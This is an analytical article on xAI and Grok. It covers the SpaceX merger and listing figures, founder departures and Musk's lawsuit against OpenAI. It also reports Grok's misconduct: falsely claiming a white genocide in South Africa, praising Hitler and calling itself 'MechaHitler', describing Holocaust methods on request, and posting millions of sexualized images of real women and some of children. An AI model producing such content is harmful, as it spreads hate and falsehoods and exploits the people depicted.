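Musk said the merger was meant to put data centers in orbit, where satellites could draw on near-constant sunlight. He wrote that AI's demand for electricity "simply cannot be met with terrestrial solutions, even in the near term", and estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. SpaceX has the rockets to launch such satellites, and xAI's trouble finding power in Memphis had shown that electricity was a real limit. But Gerut called the idea unproven and largely theoretical, and noted that Musk's announcement did not mention Grok. Musk's estimate runs to early 2029, so it is too soon to say he was wrong.

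Mac, Conger, Farrell and Copeland, reporting the merger for the Times, described it as a financial lifeline for xAI. Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) took the same view, pointing to xAI's debts and its scant revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. xAI had just announced $20 billion of new funding, but that would last only about seven months at the rate SpaceX's AI segment was using money in the first quarter of 2026. That quarter, the segment spent $7.7 billion on equipment and buildings and lost another $0.6 billion before depreciation and similar costs.

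SpaceX's existing business could not have covered the gap for long. Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that SpaceX had earned about $8 billion in 2025 before interest, tax and depreciation. The prospectus supports this, listing $7.8 billion from rockets and satellites. Those two businesses also made $8.0 billion of capital investments that year, so they had little left for AI. xAI instead gained access to the money that SpaceX could raise from the public.

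Investors disagreed about whether the merger was good for SpaceX. Ali Javaheri, an analyst at PitchBook, argued that launch, satellite internet and AI would reinforce each other and make SpaceX more than a rocket company. Michael Sobel of Scenic Management said that investors would have been "super stoked" about SpaceX going public on its own, but had reservations about a combination. The debt SpaceX took on with xAI immediately broke the terms of its own bank credit line and put it in technical default until the banks granted a waiver on March 2. SpaceX had borrowed nothing on that line during 2025, so the breach probably did little harm.

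### What the share listing disclosed

SpaceX filed its prospectus publicly on May 20, 2026, and its shares began trading on June 12. It sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each, which raised about $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, according to GISuser's *Profitable Satellites, Costly AI* (2026). After a five-for-one stock split in May, each former xAI share had become about 0.72 of a SpaceX share, worth about $97 at the listing price. Investors who had bought xAI shares at $11.97 in May 2024 now held stock worth eight times what they paid. Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI's January round was now worth about $2.6 billion.

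The prospectus gave the public its first audited look at the business that xAI bought in 2025. Its figures support the Times's description of X as a company losing value. Advertising revenue fell from $4.51 billion in 2021 to $2.32 billion in 2023 and $1.73 billion in 2024. The company also wrote off $3.8 billion of the Twitter brand's value after Musk dropped the name in 2023. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reported that X and xAI together lost $1.56 billion in 2024. Advertising revenue recovered slightly in 2025, to $1.84 billion, so Musk sold X near its low point.

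Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy* (2026) compares the results with Musk's 2022 pitch to investors. Musk had projected 69 million subscribers to Twitter's paid service by 2025, but X had 4.4 million in March 2026. He had projected revenue of $26.4 billion by 2028, and X and xAI together took in $3.2 billion in 2025. Masnick is openly hostile to Musk, but these numbers come from Musk's pitch and SpaceX's filing.

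SpaceX's filings don't show how much of X's revenue came from xAI before the 2025 sale, which is the most important question about the deal. SpaceX doesn't publish separate accounts for the two companies, and when it combined their results, it removed the payments they had made to each other, as accounting rules require. The Times's report of what the bankers told investors is still one of the few pieces of evidence on this.

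The losses grew after the X deal. The AI segment's operating loss reached $6.4 billion in 2025, and its capital spending was $12.7 billion. By the end of March 2026, SpaceX owed $29.1 billion and its cash had fallen by more than a third in three months, to $15.85 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The listing more than replaced that cash. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended in September shows $51.3 billion in cash.

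In the same report, SpaceX told investors that it was evaluating a possible combination with Tesla. Musk runs both companies, and both have public shareholders, who get regular disclosures that investors in X and xAI never had. SpaceX's shareholders would still find such a deal hard to challenge, because Musk controls the outcome of their votes. Under the bylaws in the prospectus, shareholders also need 3 percent of the stock, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, to sue on the company's behalf.

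## Accounts from inside xAI, and Musk's stated reasons

In September 2025 Musk spoke to xAI's staff for about 90 minutes, and the Times listened in. Two days later it published *Since Leaving Washington, Elon Musk Has Been All In on His A.I. Company*, which drew on the speech and accounts from unnamed sources. Gizmodo quoted the article at length but didn't name its authors, so whether Conger worked on it is unconfirmed.

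Musk told the staff, "We are the only company where the mission is truth," and said that forcing an AI to lie risked "creating a dystopian future". The Times heard these words directly, so there is little reason to doubt that he said them, but they only show how Musk describes xAI to its employees. The Times relied on its sources for how he runs the company.

Three people told the Times that one night in May 2025, Musk complained to more than 100 employees in a group chat that Grok was too woke. Later that night an engineer changed Grok's code in response. Grok then began raising South African politics in answers to unrelated questions on X, and falsely claimed that the country was committing genocide against white citizens. The message would be hard to invent, because more than 100 people could contradict the story, and anyone on X could see Grok's answers. It is less clear what Musk wanted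 done, since there is no mention in the passage Gizmodo quotes of him ordering the change or choosing the subject.

### Political neutrality and truth-seeking

Musk had accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT to be politically correct, so Grok's politics are a fair test of his alternative. The May episode followed a similar one in February 2025, when Grok was blocking results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that the company said a recent hire from OpenAI had made the change and Musk had no part in it. If so, a single employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner without his involvement.

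In July xAI rewrote Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Users soon complained of a conservative bias. One said Grok had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, when it warned that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental". Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that the new instructions explained the shift.

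The Times analyzed thousands of Grok's responses and found that its answers had changed despite Musk's promises of neutrality, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). A few screenshots would have proved little, because a chatbot's answers vary with chance and with the wording of the question. Musk, who had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", could reply that it started out too far to the left and that a move to the right brought it closer to the center. Measuring the shift can't settle whether he'd be right, because people disagree about where the center is.

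Grok's July 8 posts are much harder to defend as a correction. Four days earlier, Musk had announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Grok then attacked Hollywood's "Jewish executives", praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" (Ha, 2025, *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'*). When a user asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described the Holocaust's methods, according to a Times report that PolitiFact cited. Members of a congressional task force wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*).

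xAI's first statement, on Grok's account that evening, promised to remove the posts and added that the company was "training only truth-seeking". Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) carried it. By July 12 xAI had apologized and given a cause, an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" that had been active for 16 hours. It said the fault was independent of the language model behind Grok, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

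That explanation covers only what failed. The September article offered a reason for the update. According to the Times, Musk had "seized control" of the chatbot from several researchers and handed it to two other employees, who tried to make it edgier so that it would go viral on X. The two accounts are compatible. If the sources are right, xAI wanted attention that week rather than neutrality or truth.

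Musk's defenders can point out that xAI admitted the fault and withdrew the update within a day. But by his own reasoning, these episodes are more serious than ordinary bugs, because he had argued that an AI taught to shade the truth is dangerous. His company had twice in four months changed Grok in ways that made it less truthful, once to protect him and once after he complained about its politics.

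### Sexualized images and the safety argument

The best evidence on how carefully xAI runs Grok comes from outside the company. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women on X in nine days.

On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded the chatbot's public account with photos of women and children, asking it to undress the people pictured or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. Using data from the analytics company Tweet Binder, the reporters found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

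To estimate how many of the images were sexual, the reporters ran 525,000 of them through two AI models. The first picked out images containing women, and the second classified those as sexual or not. The second model was apparently OpenAI's moderation tool, which the article links to. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research group, separately estimated a much higher number.

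| | The Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| Dates of those images | January 1 to 7 | December 29 to January 8 |
| People counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share sexualized | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

CCDH's total of 4.6 million images comes from The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The longer period added only about 200,000 images, so it explains at most a sixth of the 1.2 million gap. Sampling error explains almost none of it, because a random sample of 20,000 gives a percentage accurate to within one point. Most of the difference must come from what each side counted. CCDH included men and children and classed any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexual, while the Times aimed for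 a conservative figure.

CCDH also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. That estimate is less precise because it rests on so few images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and someone had to judge ages from appearance. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and his appeal was pending when the article appeared. The Times's lower figure doesn't depend on CCDH's work. Neither estimate shows how many of the images depicted real people who had not consented, though the reporters found both celebrities and ordinary users among the women depicted.

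On January 8, X restricted image creation to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. About a week later, it said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the limits did not cover Grok's own app and website. X declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. Neither X nor xAI answered the reporters' questions. By February, xAI was saying it had updated Grok to block such images, according to Fortune (2026).

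These images count against Musk's belief that his own AI efforts are safer than his competitors'. Other tools could make such pictures, but experts on online harassment told the Times that the scale and public nature of their spread on X were unique. Musk had helped to popularize the feature, and the first restriction on it made it a paid feature. The images don't directly refute his safety argument, because he founded xAI out of a stated fear that people would lose control of AI, and Grok was doing what its users asked.

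New Mexico has sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). The warnings are so far only an allegation, but if the state can produce them, they will be stronger evidence than anything unnamed employees have told reporters.

X's head of product boasted on January 6 of the highest engagement in the platform's history, and Grok's downloads peaked that month at 20 million. By May, downloads had fallen by more than half, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026).

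### Why Musk says he must build it first

Musk's account of the danger has also changed. In 2023 he said that AGI was coming anyway and that he would rather take part than watch. In August 2026 he went further in a call with the staff of Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. He told them that AI would inevitably become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, took the remarks from a report in The Information. Landymore called them senseless and asked why it matters who builds such an AI first if nobody can control it.

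One possible answer is that if people are going to lose control of AI, its values at that point matter a great deal, and so does who trains it. This would fit Musk's earlier claim that an AI curious about humanity would spare it. But the argument only works if xAI gives its models better values than other developers do. That case would be difficult to make after MechaHitler, and Landymore points out that Musk did not coherently make it.

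By this argument, speed also matters more than caution, especially for a company that is losing. Musk told the same meeting that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. In February he had told xAI's staff, "What matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

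In 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same objection about the pause letter as Reid Hoffman, Fortune (2024) reported. He also said Musk promised truth while endorsing conspiracy theories on X.

### The departures

All 11 men who founded xAI with Musk had left by late March 2026. The Next Web (2026) blamed a management style that suits hardware engineering better than research, where the best people can easily find other jobs. More than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok also quit, were laid off or were fired after SpaceX bought the company that February, according to several unnamed people cited in Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus*. Some went to Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines.

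The evidence that people left because xAI had abandoned its scientific aims comes from the September 2025 article, and is narrower than a reader might infer from these numbers. The Times reported that xAI's sexualized chatbots had "frustrated" some researchers, who thought the company was straying from its mission and told colleagues they were leaving because of the bots. The passages Gizmodo quotes don't name or count these researchers, or identify any co-founder as one of them.

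Those who spoke publicly gave other reasons. Robert Keele, the departing general counsel, said he wasn't seeing enough of his two toddlers. Mike Liberatore, the chief financial officer, left after 102 days and joined OpenAI. He said he had worked more than 120 hours a week at xAI. The Daily Beast reported both accounts and cited a Financial Times report in which employees said Musk's politics were hurting morale and recruitment. That complaint is relevant to neutrality, though it concerns Musk's behavior more than Grok's. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed arguments over management and finances, but Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, disputed much of that report. People who resign have reasons to be tactful in public, and those who speak anonymously may have grievances, so neither group's account is complete.

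Two of the best-known founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, resigned within about a day of each other in February 2026. Field (2026) reports in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* that Wu wrote that it was time for his next chapter and Ba that it was "time to recalibrate [his] gradient on the big picture", phrases that reveal little.

Musk addressed the turnover at a staff meeting on February 10, which the Times again heard. He said some people are "better suited for the early stages of a company", a remark Seed Daily quoted from the Times. A month later, according to Fortune (2026), he said xAI had not been built right and that he was going back through rejected job applications to find people it should have hired. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because the people he had praised as suited to the early stages were the ones who had built xAI.

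Conger and Mac (2026) wrote about the February meeting and led with Musk's plan for a factory on the moon, where xAI would build AI satellites and launch them with a giant catapult. xAI posted the full 45-minute recording on X within a day (TechBriefly, 2026). Readers could then compare the reporters' quotations with what Musk said and judge what they had left out, which they could not do for the September 2025 article.

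### Profit and the OpenAI trial

Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Unlike in staff meetings and interviews, he testified under oath and faced questions from OpenAI's lawyers. He also had a lot to gain, because he was seeking $150 billion in damages and an order to undo OpenAI's for-profit plans, which would have badly hurt xAI's best-known competitor.

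Cade Metz and Mike Isaac, not Conger, covered the first day of testimony for the Times in *OpenAI trial starts with two very different tales* (2026). "It is not OK to steal a charity," Musk told the jury. He said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google after Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital life. This matches the account of their falling-out he gave on CNBC in 2023. Repeating the story under oath makes it more credible, but Musk is the source for both versions.

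Musk acknowledged taking part in discussions about a for-profit arm and said he had no objection to one "as long as the tail did not wag the dog". He said he quit because the other founders wanted too much equity in it and because creating it had become too annoying. By his own account, he objected to how large the for-profit arm would be and who would own it, not to profit itself. That is a much narrower complaint than his 2023 warning about a "profit-maximizing demon".

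William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, called the suit "sour grapes" and told the jury that Musk left OpenAI when he didn't get his way. Savitt's team argued that Musk said nothing when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and took an interest again only after ChatGPT became a hit in 2022.

Musk gave his most damaging answer when Savitt asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, which means training a model to imitate the output of another, usually larger one. Musk said that AI companies generally do this. When Savitt took that as a yes, Musk replied, "Partly." WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models* gives the exchange "as best as WIRED could capture it". The Times's wording differs slightly, but both versions include "partly". Musk later told the court that it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI", a remark TechRound credits to Reuters.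 That is a milder claim, because validating a model means checking it rather than training it.

Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called the admission perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far. It is strong evidence because Musk had no reason to volunteer it, though "partly" leaves open how much xAI copied and when. The admission also weakens his case for neutrality, because xAI had been training on the output of a lab he accused of political bias. Some of the bias he later complained about in Grok could have come from OpenAI's models, though nobody has shown that it did.

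On May 18, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026) and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Musk complained on X that the case had been decided on timing, and his lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

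The time limit for suing was three years, so the verdict implies that Musk knew, or should have known, of the grounds for his complaint by August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The delay gives some support to the "sour grapes" argument. But a person can be slow to act on a sincere objection, and Musk had complained on Twitter as early as September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

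OpenAI had also argued that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival AI business. This defense applies when plaintiffs have themselves acted wrongly in the matter. The jurors never reached that question, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Outside the courthouse, Savitt called the case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", the Daily Journal reported.

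The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair. Musk never presented xAI as a charity, and someone can run a business and still object to turning a nonprofit into one. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years on the understanding, he says, that it would stay a nonprofit. But he told Tucker Carlson in 2023 that the danger was investors' demands distorting a powerful AI. If that is the danger, xAI is no safer from it than OpenAI, because xAI raised more than $40 billion from investors who expected a return and now belongs to a company with public shareholders.
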